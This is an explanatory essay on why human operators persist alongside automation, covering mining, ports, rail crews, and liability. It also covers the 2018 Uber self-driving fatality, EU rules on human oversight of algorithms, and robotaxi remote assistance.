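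AutoHaul shows that heavy trains can run on open track without a driver on board, but not that busier railways could do the same. The Pilbara network has about one of these level crossings for every 40 km of track, while Britain has one roughly every 3 km of route. Rio Tinto also paid for the equipment and kept all the savings. On a shared railway, the track owner might have to buy the lasers while the train companies saved the wages.

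### Beyond the Pilbara

Driverless trucks have spread fastest in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 worldwide in July 2026, including some equipped to run without a driver that may not yet do so. China had 3,843 of them, up from 562 two years earlier. Australia had 1,024 in July 2025, according to Mining Technology, followed by Canada and Chile.

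*Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that one Chinese supplier, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines. Another, EACON Mining Technology (2026), has helped put into service a 136-tonne electric truck with no cab, so a mine cannot put a driver back in it if the automation performs poorly. Mines in Brazil and the United States are also adopting driverless trucks.

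High wages probably help to explain why Australia started early, but China's lead shows that mines can adopt driverless trucks even where drivers are paid less than in the Pilbara. Buying new driverless trucks may also cost less than converting old ones.

Automation doesn't require keeping the public out entirely, since AutoHaul trains cross highways and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Keeping strangers away makes automation easier because the company can train everyone who remains and put a screen in every vehicle, though the Jimblebar collision happened despite both precautions.

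The effect of control by one company is harder to test, because at nearly every mine one company can redraw the roads, set the traffic rules and collect the savings, and there are few other mines to compare. Such control is clearly not enough to remove drivers. BHP runs its own ore railway in the same region, with similar distances and labour costs, and still had drivers on its trains in 2024.

### Jobs and towns

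Mining companies told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that they had generally made nobody redundant when they automated equipment, and Rio Tinto expected no redundancies from AutoHaul in 2019. But a company can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. At one mine in Chile, managers interviewed more than 200 employees for work with the driverless system and accepted 80.

An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028, Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. At the Boddington gold mine, many former drivers now supervise machines from a control room, while others left rather than retrain.

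Moving work to Perth also affects mining towns. In a news report on Dailymotion, a speaker describing the unions' concerns points out that governments have spent heavily on making these towns habitable, and asks what will happen to them without the jobs. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the towns would lose. A town loses less when a fly-in worker's job moves to Perth than when a resident's does, because fly-in workers spend much of their pay elsewhere.

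## Container ports, train crews and bargaining power

A mining company that moves its truck controllers to Perth faces complaints from a few remote towns. Port operators who fall out with their dockworkers can lose the trade of a whole coast, as American ports did for three days in October 2024. Union power is therefore a common explanation for the crane operators and train crews who remain. The claim is that unions preserve operators where a strike would stop the whole business, and it has four premises:

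- The operators can halt the business by refusing to work.
- Neither the owner nor the customers can easily go around them.
- A stoppage would cost the owner more than keeping the operators does.
- The union uses its power to keep the jobs instead of selling them.

New York's elevator operators stopped much of the city in 1945 but had lost most of their jobs by 1963, so the first premise is not enough on its own. The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a crane operator costs $150,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $90,000, a saving of $60,000. If the operator would give up the job for $40,000 a year, any payment between $40,000 and $60,000 leaves both sides better off. A strong union can push the payment towards $60,000, but the employer still eliminates the job. The union would refuse only if its members valued their jobs at more than the machine saves, or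 if its leaders feared that a smaller union could not defend the next deal.

### Four kinds of bargain

| Bargain | What the employer accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | It may not use a certain machine | Remotely operated ship cranes on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts |
| Minimum crew | It may use the machine but must staff it | The third pilot on some Boeing 737s |
| Share of the gains | It pays workers part of what it saves | Pacific coast ports from 1960 |
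| Attrition with job guarantees | It removes posts only as people leave or transfer | Line 1 of the Paris metro |

The main drawback of attrition for the employer is that it takes time. American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Under agreements from the late 1970s onwards, railways typically did not replace brakemen who retired, and paid the remaining crew extra for working without them.

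A minimum crew requirement can block automation as effectively as a ban, because the employer has to pay for both the machine and the person it was meant to replace. Some port operators made this complaint to the US Government Accountability Office, according to its report *Port Infrastructure* (2024).

### From the ship to the truck

At a container terminal, dockworkers called lashers board the ship and unfasten the rods that hold the stacks of containers together. A ship-to-shore crane on the quay then lifts each container off. The crane operator at a conventional terminal sits in a cab high above the ship. At a highly automated terminal, software controls most of the crane's movement, and an operator in an office watches by camera and guides the rest.

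The crane sets the container on a driverless vehicle, which carries it across a fenced area to the yard. A gantry crane, which straddles the stacks, then lifts it into place. Software assigns each container a position, and the cranes can reshuffle the stacks in quiet hours so that the next containers to leave are on top. When a truck arrives, cameras and radio tags identify it at the gate. A gantry crane brings the container, and a remote operator often guides it for the last few inches onto the truck.

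GAO compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones in June 2023. It counted a port as having the equipment if at least one of its terminals had it.

| Equipment | What people still do | US ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gates | Check records and deal with errors | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Automated gantry cranes | Guide some lifts remotely | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
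| Driverless guided vehicles | Repair them and deal with stoppages | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Automated straddle carriers, which both carry and stack | Guide some lifts remotely | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Remote ship-to-shore cranes | Operate them from an office | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Remote operation moves the crane operator out of the cab but does not necessarily eliminate the job. It can also make the work worse. One American terminal tried remote yard cranes and went back to cabs because the operators disliked working remotely and were slower. Rain or fog can also obscure a camera's view when a person in the cab could still see.

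### Rotterdam, China and the two American coasts

Rotterdam's dockworkers are well organised, yet the port has had driverless vehicles and automated stacking cranes since 1993. In January 2016 the dockworkers held a 24-hour strike over the jobs that new automated terminals would eliminate. Later that year they won job guarantees until 2020, but the terminals stayed automated. As in Paris, a strong union bargained over what would happen to its members rather than whether to automate.

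China opened large automated terminals at Qingdao and Shanghai in 2017. Independent unions are illegal there, which fits the claim about union power. But these were also huge new terminals, and several of the people GAO interviewed said that automation pays only above a certain volume. One put the minimum at 2.5–3 million standard 20-foot containers a year, more than most American ports handle. Ports that mainly move containers from one ship to another, such as Singapore, also find automation easier because they deal with fewer trucks. Comparing China with the United States therefore cannot separate the effect of unions from the effects of size, new land and type of traffic.

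The two American coasts make a better comparison. Five of the ten ports compared are on the Pacific, where the union has accepted automation in its contract since 2008. The other five are on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where a different union has resisted it. In 2023 each group had two ports with automated cargo equipment: Los Angeles and Long Beach in the west, New York and Virginia in the east. The Pacific ports should have been far ahead if the contract were the main obstacle. But only the two Californian ports used driverless vehicles and straddle carriers. The contracts may have affected which machines the ports bought more than whether they automated at all, though ten ports are too few to be sure.

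### Two agreements of 1960

In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the ILWU, the Pacific coast dockworkers' union, let employers drop restrictive work rules and bring in machinery. The rules had required larger gangs than some jobs needed and sometimes made workers handle the same cargo twice. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the changes.

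The union's leader, Harry Bridges, expected machines to come anyway and wanted the workers to be paid for accepting them. Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the wage guarantee was hardly needed. Newer workers without full registration had much less protection. By 1971 containers had changed the work so much that the union went on strike for a total of 134 days over the following months, but it did not win back the old work gangs.

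In 2008 the ILWU accepted the employers' right to install automated equipment and secured maintenance work for its members. When a Los Angeles terminal planned to bring in driverless straddle carriers in 2019, the union still campaigned against the building permit. The campaign delayed the project but did not stop it.

On the Atlantic coast, an arbitration board settled a similar dispute in November 1960. Companies had begun packing containers at inland warehouses, which took work away from the docks. The board made them pay a royalty of between 35 cents and a dollar for each ton that outsiders had packed, depending on the type of ship. Its award is reprinted in the *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the employers' alliance (USMX) and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Two more royalties followed in 1971 and 1977. Two of the three now go to dockworkers as extra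 pay, and the other goes to their health care.

Each royalty is still a dollar a ton, so a container with 12 tons of cargo packed elsewhere brings in $24 for extra pay and $12 for health care. A dollar in 1960 was worth about eleven dollars today. Growing traffic has made up for some of the loss, but because the payment is fixed, workers get a smaller share of the gains each year that prices rise.

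### The strike of October 2024

The ILA broke off contract talks in June 2024 after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate. On 1 October its members stopped work from Maine to Texas, in what USMX calls the union's first strike in nearly half a century. *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos* (Schuler, 2025) reports that they went back after three days with a tentative agreement on wages and an extension of the old contract to 15 January 2025.

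Automation took three months longer to settle than pay. In December the union's leaders met Donald Trump, then president-elect, at his Florida home. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, said the meeting strengthened the union's position, according to WorkBoat. Political support may therefore have mattered as well as the threat of another strike. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, which runs to 30 September 2030.

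The ILA says it won "full protection against automation". The text of the contract is more limited:

- It bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, and defines these as "devoid of human interaction".
- It bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes.
- It allows new remote gantry cranes in the yard, but the operator must control both the vertical and horizontal movement when serving ships and trucks.
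- It requires at least one operator for each of these cranes whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

The definition of full automation is narrow. Even some of the most automated terminals abroad use remote operators for part of the work, so a terminal could replace most of its staff without being "devoid of human interaction". The rule on yard cranes is more restrictive. If a terminal had 20 cranes and each remote operator could look after five, it would need four operators, but the contract requires 20. At the current top rate of $54 an hour and 6,000 hours a year each, the other 16 positions would cost about $5 million a year before overtime and benefits.

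For other new technology, the contract sets out a procedure instead of giving the union a veto. An employer must notify the union before buying the equipment and then has 120 days to negotiate locally. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can also ask for an audit of how the technology works in practice. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour despite the contract's general ban on strikes.

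The deal raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, or 62%, so a machine that replaces an operator will save much more in 2030 than in 2024. Employers will then have a stronger reason to seek an end to the deal's automation bans, and the union will have more to lose by agreeing.

### What automation earns

Terminal owners have found automation less rewarding than they hoped. In a 2017 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported by APM Research Lab, port executives and other experts thought automation could cut operating costs by 25–55% and raise productivity by 10–35%. In practice, they said, costs had fallen by 15–35% and productivity by 7–15%. If a terminal that moves 100 containers an hour slows by 10%, a ship with 3,000 to move spends over three hours longer in port.

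Employers on the Pacific coast published a more favourable study in 2022. It found that cargo volumes grew more at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach than at neighbouring conventional terminals between January 2020 and February 2022. Ports were unusually congested during those pandemic years, and the employers had an interest in the result. Still, the comparison suggests that automated terminals can do well when space is short, because their cranes stack containers more tightly.

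The more independent evidence on automation is mixed or unfavourable. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. GAO found too few studies to draw broad conclusions and relied on interviews. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower after several years. Another operator had doubled its terminal's capacity and called the terminal the most productive in the country, but its total labour costs had risen, partly because the terminal had expanded.

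Journalists sometimes cite a World Bank index as evidence that American ports need more automation. No American port reached its top 50 for 2023, while East and Southeast Asian ports took 13 of the first 20 places (Schuler, 2024, *U.S. Port Efficiency Rankings Spark Heated Debate as ILA-USMX Labor Negotiations Intensify*). The index measures how long ships spend in port, which also depends on weather, ship size and congestion on land.

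A few American ports and operators said it could take 10–20 years or more to recover the cost of automated equipment, by which time the equipment might be worn out. A terminal that spends $500 million and recovers it over 15 years gains about $33 million a year. If it borrowed the money at 6%, the first year's interest would be $30 million.

With returns this low, many ports would have kept their crane operators even without union resistance. Union rules can reduce returns, as the one-operator rule does, but McKinsey's respondents came from around the world, so American contracts cannot be the only reason for the disappointing results. Unions better explain why employers agreed to forgo some automation at large, crowded terminals, where it is most likely to be profitable.

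### Guards and train doors in Britain

British railways are a clearer test of how much workers gain from being able to stop the business, because drivers and guards belong largely to different unions and can strike separately. Traditionally, a guard closed the doors and signalled to the driver that it was safe to leave. Since the 1980s, drivers on many commuter trains have closed the doors themselves and checked that it was safe to leave, using mirrors or cameras. The technology is simple, and by 2016 about a third of trains worked this way.

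That year the train company Southern began turning its guards into "on-board supervisors", who would help passengers but no longer control the doors. A train could leave without a supervisor in exceptional circumstances. The guards' union, RMT, struck repeatedly, but Southern kept many trains running and carried out the change. When the drivers' union, ASLEF, struck in December 2016, almost every Southern train stopped. The drivers settled in November 2017 for a 28.5% pay rise over five years and a promise that a second, safety-trained person would normally be aboard.

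The drivers could stop the service, and they used that power partly to bargain for concessions in return for accepting the new door arrangements. The guards, whose jobs were at stake, had less power. On Merseyrail, which serves the Liverpool area, drivers refused to cross the guards' picket lines, and the company eventually agreed to keep a guard on every train. ScotRail also kept its guards, under a compromise where the driver opens the doors and the guard closes them.

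Both sides argued about safety. The rail regulator concluded in January 2017 that drivers could safely control the doors on Southern if they had suitable equipment, procedures and training. The industry's safety body, RSSB, found no increase in risk from dispatching trains without a guard. RMT replied that official investigators had examined ten accidents since 2011 in which doors had trapped and dragged a passenger, and that eight of them involved trains without a guard in charge of the doors.

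Only a third of trains ran that way, yet they accounted for eight of the ten accidents. This is weak evidence that guards would have prevented the accidents, because those trains were mostly busy commuter services, with more passengers boarding at more stops. If they accounted for half of all boardings, eight or more of ten accidents would involve them by chance about once in 18 times. Investigators also choose which accidents to examine. The figures are still a reason to improve cameras and door sensors. Guards can also make fatal mistakes. In 2011 a guard at James Street station in Liverpool signalled a train to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against it, and she fell and died.

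The dispute over doors concerns only part of a guard's value. A guard can also help in an evacuation, deal with violence and assist disabled passengers at stations without staff. Statistics on door accidents would not measure these benefits.

### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. Its engineer (train driver) was working alone. He parked on a slope, set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to supply the air brakes. After he left, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, and the air that kept the air brakes applied slowly leaked away.

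The train rolled about 7 miles and derailed at 65 mph in the centre of Lac-Mégantic (Occupational Health & Safety, 2014). Nearly 6 million litres of oil spilled, and the explosions and fire killed 47 people. Investigators estimated that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes. The engineer had set seven and tested them with the locomotive's air brakes still on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone.

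A second person could have helped set more brakes and might have questioned the test, but a colleague trained by the same railway might also have made the same error. The investigators could not conclude whether working alone had contributed to the mistake. They identified 18 factors, including poor maintenance and weak oversight, and UPI (2014) quotes the board's chair as saying the causes went "far beyond the actions of any single person".

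### Two people on American freight trains

The accident led US regulators to consider a minimum crew size, although the largest American railways all still used two people. An engineer drives, while a conductor manages the train as a whole, talks to dispatchers and gets out to deal with faults. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* attributes those two-person crews to labour agreements. Some smaller railways already ran trains with one person.

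A federal rule would protect the second crew member's job more securely than a contract, which employers can reopen. Freight rail unions also cannot rely on strikes as dockworkers do. In December 2022, Congress imposed a contract on them to prevent a national rail stoppage. The power to stop the business may be of little use to workers if a strike would do so much damage that the government forbids it.

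The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A court cancelled the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had also tried to block state laws on crew size. The agency proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. It issued the final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, in 2024.

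The rule requires two people on most trains. Smaller railways that notify the agency and meet certain safety conditions can keep established one-person operations, and can start new ones that carry no high-risk hazardous materials. A large railway needs special approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. Aircraft manufacturers face a similar test in Europe. The lack of data was a reason not to require a second person on American trains in 2019, but since 2024 it has made it harder for railways to remove one.

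The agency pointed out that accidents caused by human error rose 41% between 2013 and 2022, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles. But the largest railways ran no one-person crews, so most of the increase probably happened on trains with two people. The increase may mean that freight trains need more attention, but it is weak evidence about whether a second person provides it.

The agency's other evidence was about what conductors do. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, so walking to a fault at the far end can take nearly an hour. A lone engineer who goes to fix it leaves nobody in the cab. Firefighters said a second person could tell them what a damaged train was carrying, and others described conductors uncoupling a stopped train to let an ambulance through a level crossing. One former engineer described a conductor who ran to the front of the locomotive to warn a child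 on the track after the horn and bell had failed.

These accounts show that a conductor can be useful, but they do not compare conductors with alternatives, such as a colleague who meets trains by road. The clearest danger the agency named was a lone engineer collapsing while the train kept moving. An alerter largely removes that danger by sounding an alarm and then applying the brakes if the engineer stops responding. The rule already requires one on many one-person trains. The agency had too little data to put a value on the rule's benefits.

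Six railways and two trade groups challenged the two-person crew rule. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them, two to one, on 11 August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The majority held that a safety agency may act on research, expert judgment and public comments without waiting for enough crashes to produce firm statistics. The dissenting judge objected that the agency had relied on much the same evidence it had found inadequate in 2019, and had identified no accident that a second crew member would have prevented. She also criticised it for leaving the railways' labour costs out of its analysis. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the majority gave those costs little weight, partly because the agency could still approve one-person crews.

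Public alarm helped the unions' campaign. Reuters links the rule to the intense scrutiny that followed the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, when cars carrying toxic chemicals spilled their contents and caught fire. That train had three people aboard, and an overheated wheel bearing caused the derailment.

The rule, adopted under President Biden, also survived a change of government. The engineers' union, BLET, congratulated the Trump administration on defending it in court. After the ruling, the railway associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. Even if they got the rule overturned, the largest railways would still have to negotiate with the unions before running a train with a one-person crew.

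## Operators kept for liability and legitimacy

A freight conductor can walk back to a fault or set a hand brake, though nobody knows how often this prevents an accident. Some other operators can do much less, and critics suspect that companies and lawmakers keep them to take the blame or to reassure the public. The liability argument is that someone must answer for what a machine does, so a person should stay in charge even with little control over it. The legitimacy argument is that the public will accept some decisions only if a human makes or approves them.

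### Four tests for a nominal operator

A nominal operator, who is formally in charge but cannot change the outcome, fails at least one of four tests:

| Test | What the person needs | Someone who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough of it to notice, decide and act before the harm | The Washington train operator in 2009, who saw the stopped train too late |
| Information | A true picture of what is happening | The crew at Three Mile Island, who had no gauge for the water in the reactor |
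| Competence | The skill to choose and carry out the right action | The Air France copilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude |
| Power | The ability to overrule the machine and anyone else in charge | The United flight engineer in 1978, who warned of low fuel but could not order a landing |

The answer depends on the hazard. The same Washington operator could have stopped for a person on a straight stretch of track.

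Operators can have more than a nominal role even if they rarely have to act. A pilot may never face an engine fire but still be able to handle one. Reactor operators can be an effective fallback even when the safety analysis does not rely on their actions, and so can metro attendants who drive only when the equipment fails.

People who explain decisions or hear appeals have a different job from operators who watch a machine. A bank employee who reviews a refused loan can take a week, but needs the file and the power to reverse the refusal. A bank can employ such a reviewer without having anyone watch the machine.

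### Answerable without control

One argument for keeping someone answerable is that victims need compensation, an explanation of what happened and, if the conduct was bad enough, someone to punish. But the company has more money than an operator and can explain more about the accident. Punishing an operator who could not have prevented the accident is unfair and gives designers no reason to build a better system.

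In large organisations, so many programmers and managers contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible when it fails. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands". One argument for holding operators liable is that they are at least easy to identify. But the difficulty of assigning responsibility is a better reason to record who made each design decision than to blame whoever sat closest to the machine.

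The next premise is that legal duties fall on persons, since a machine cannot hold a licence or go to prison. But companies are legal persons too, and lawmakers can give them those duties. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences while an approved car drives itself, and an authorised company will be responsible for how the car drives.

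Many people think that only a human should sentence a criminal or take a child from its parents, because such decisions call for mercy and for attention to facts that no designer foresaw. Someone who signs whatever the computer recommends provides neither, so this view supports giving decision-makers time and real power, and counts against keeping operators in name only.

Holding operators responsible may do more good before an accident than after one. A captain who expects to take the blame for a crash has a reason to refuse to fly an unsafe aircraft, and the authority to do so. Employees who would lose their jobs for refusing a shift have the same reason to refuse but much less freedom to act on it.

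### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

Elish, an anthropologist, traces the problem partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but nobody certifies the handover itself. If the pilot then fails to cope, as on Air France flight 447, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot's failure is the only one left to record.

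News coverage can have a similar effect. Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. A later Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it hard to control.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians saw a message wrongly indicating that no dose had been delivered. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to become crumple zones when an accident gets heavy publicity at once and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

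Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and chose famous accidents, so the article cannot show how often operators become moral crumple zones. The operators in these cases also made mistakes. Before applying the term to someone, we need to know how much that person could have done to prevent the accident.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

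| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
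| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber suppressed hard braking for one second because it feared false alarms. After that, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph.

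The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, partly because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes.

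An attentive person in Vasquez's seat would have passed all four tests. Her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. If we counted only the time after the alert, Vasquez would be a nominal operator, because nobody can stop a car in a fifth of a second. She had a clear view, three weeks' training and 73 earlier trips around the route in autonomous mode, and she could take control by braking or steering.

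Uber had made it hard for its drivers to stay attentive. They spent hours watching a system in which they rarely had to intervene, a task at which Bainbridge expected people to fail. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars. It filmed the drivers but seldom checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's gaze in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

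The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between Uber and Vasquez. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County attorney, who had taken the case because of a potential conflict of interest in the county where Herzberg died, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (KPBS, 2019). The attorney also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide.

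In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that a crash was bound to happen once Uber left drivers alone in the cars.

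Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019), but only the driver, Vasquez, faced a criminal charge. She is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she could have prevented the death, so some of the blame was fair. But she also took blame for a system whose designers had relied on her to make up for its known weaknesses.

### How people divide blame

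Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people generally blame the human more in such crashes. In five studies, they described imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each was to blame on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

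If the main driver was right and the backup wrongly intervened, participants mostly blamed the backup, and it made no reliable difference whether this was a person or a machine. The results changed when both made a mistake, as in Tempe:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Compared with cars with one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
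| 3. Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper stories | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper stories, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study is the best guide to public opinion, and it found a small difference of 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.3. That is a weak basis for Awad and Levine's worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers, especially since jurors hear days of evidence and argument.

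Another result helps explain why a company might want a human backup. In the second study, participants gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and 59.5 when it made the same mistake with a human backup. Some of that drop is reasonable, since a second party was also at fault. But in the first study, the machine also received about 11 points less blame with a human backup than with a machine backup. These larger effects come from people recruited online, and the representative study did not repeat the comparisons.

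### Laws that require a person

European law sometimes requires human involvement in decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

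Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having an employee approve every result. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. Under the ruling, an agency is still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

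Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their results, overrule them and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match three of the four tests for a nominal operator, but neither article sets a minimum time for a decision, so an overseer with full authority but only 20 seconds per case could still be nominal.

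Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. There is therefore little experience of how it works.

### Whether reviewers correct errors

The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) thinks requirements like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. If people cannot, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and allow "vendors and agencies to shirk accountability". Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

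A reviewer can make a system less accurate even while catching most of its errors. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions. That corrects 30 cases and spoils about 48. In general, if the algorithm's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct decisions, review improves accuracy only when

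ce > f(1 − e).

In this example, f must be below about 3.2%. The better the algorithm, the more careful its reviewer has to be.

The evidence mostly supports Green's doubts about accuracy. In a study of bail decisions in a large American city, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though working together tended to help where the people were already better than the AI.

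Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are the best counterexample. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers could notice that a score did not fit because they had other information about the families, which a reviewer who sees only the score would lack.

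Those results suggest choosing reviewers who have information the machine lacks, and giving them time to use it. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises an interview about bans on Gmail accounts, in which Green noted that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. Someone who must decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

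Defenders of Article 22 can also reply that accuracy is only one of its aims. A person refused a loan may want to hear the reasons and correct a mistake in the file, and Green's public review of the whole system would not let them do either. This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but a much weaker one for requiring someone to approve every decision in advance.

### When the safety driver leaves

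Robotaxis show what happens to responsibility when nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo, the largest American operator, has carried members of the public without safety drivers since 2020. Tesla began its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel in front of them. In January 2026 it started offering some rides without an employee on board.

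Waymo still uses remote staff to assist its driverless cars. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, it can send a question to a person who sees its camera images and suggests what to do. The car keeps control of its steering and brakes. These assistants would be too slow to help when a pedestrian steps into the road, but they are a useful fallback when the car has already stopped.

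Early in 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that the assistants fell behind, and stalled cars blocked streets until the company suspended service.

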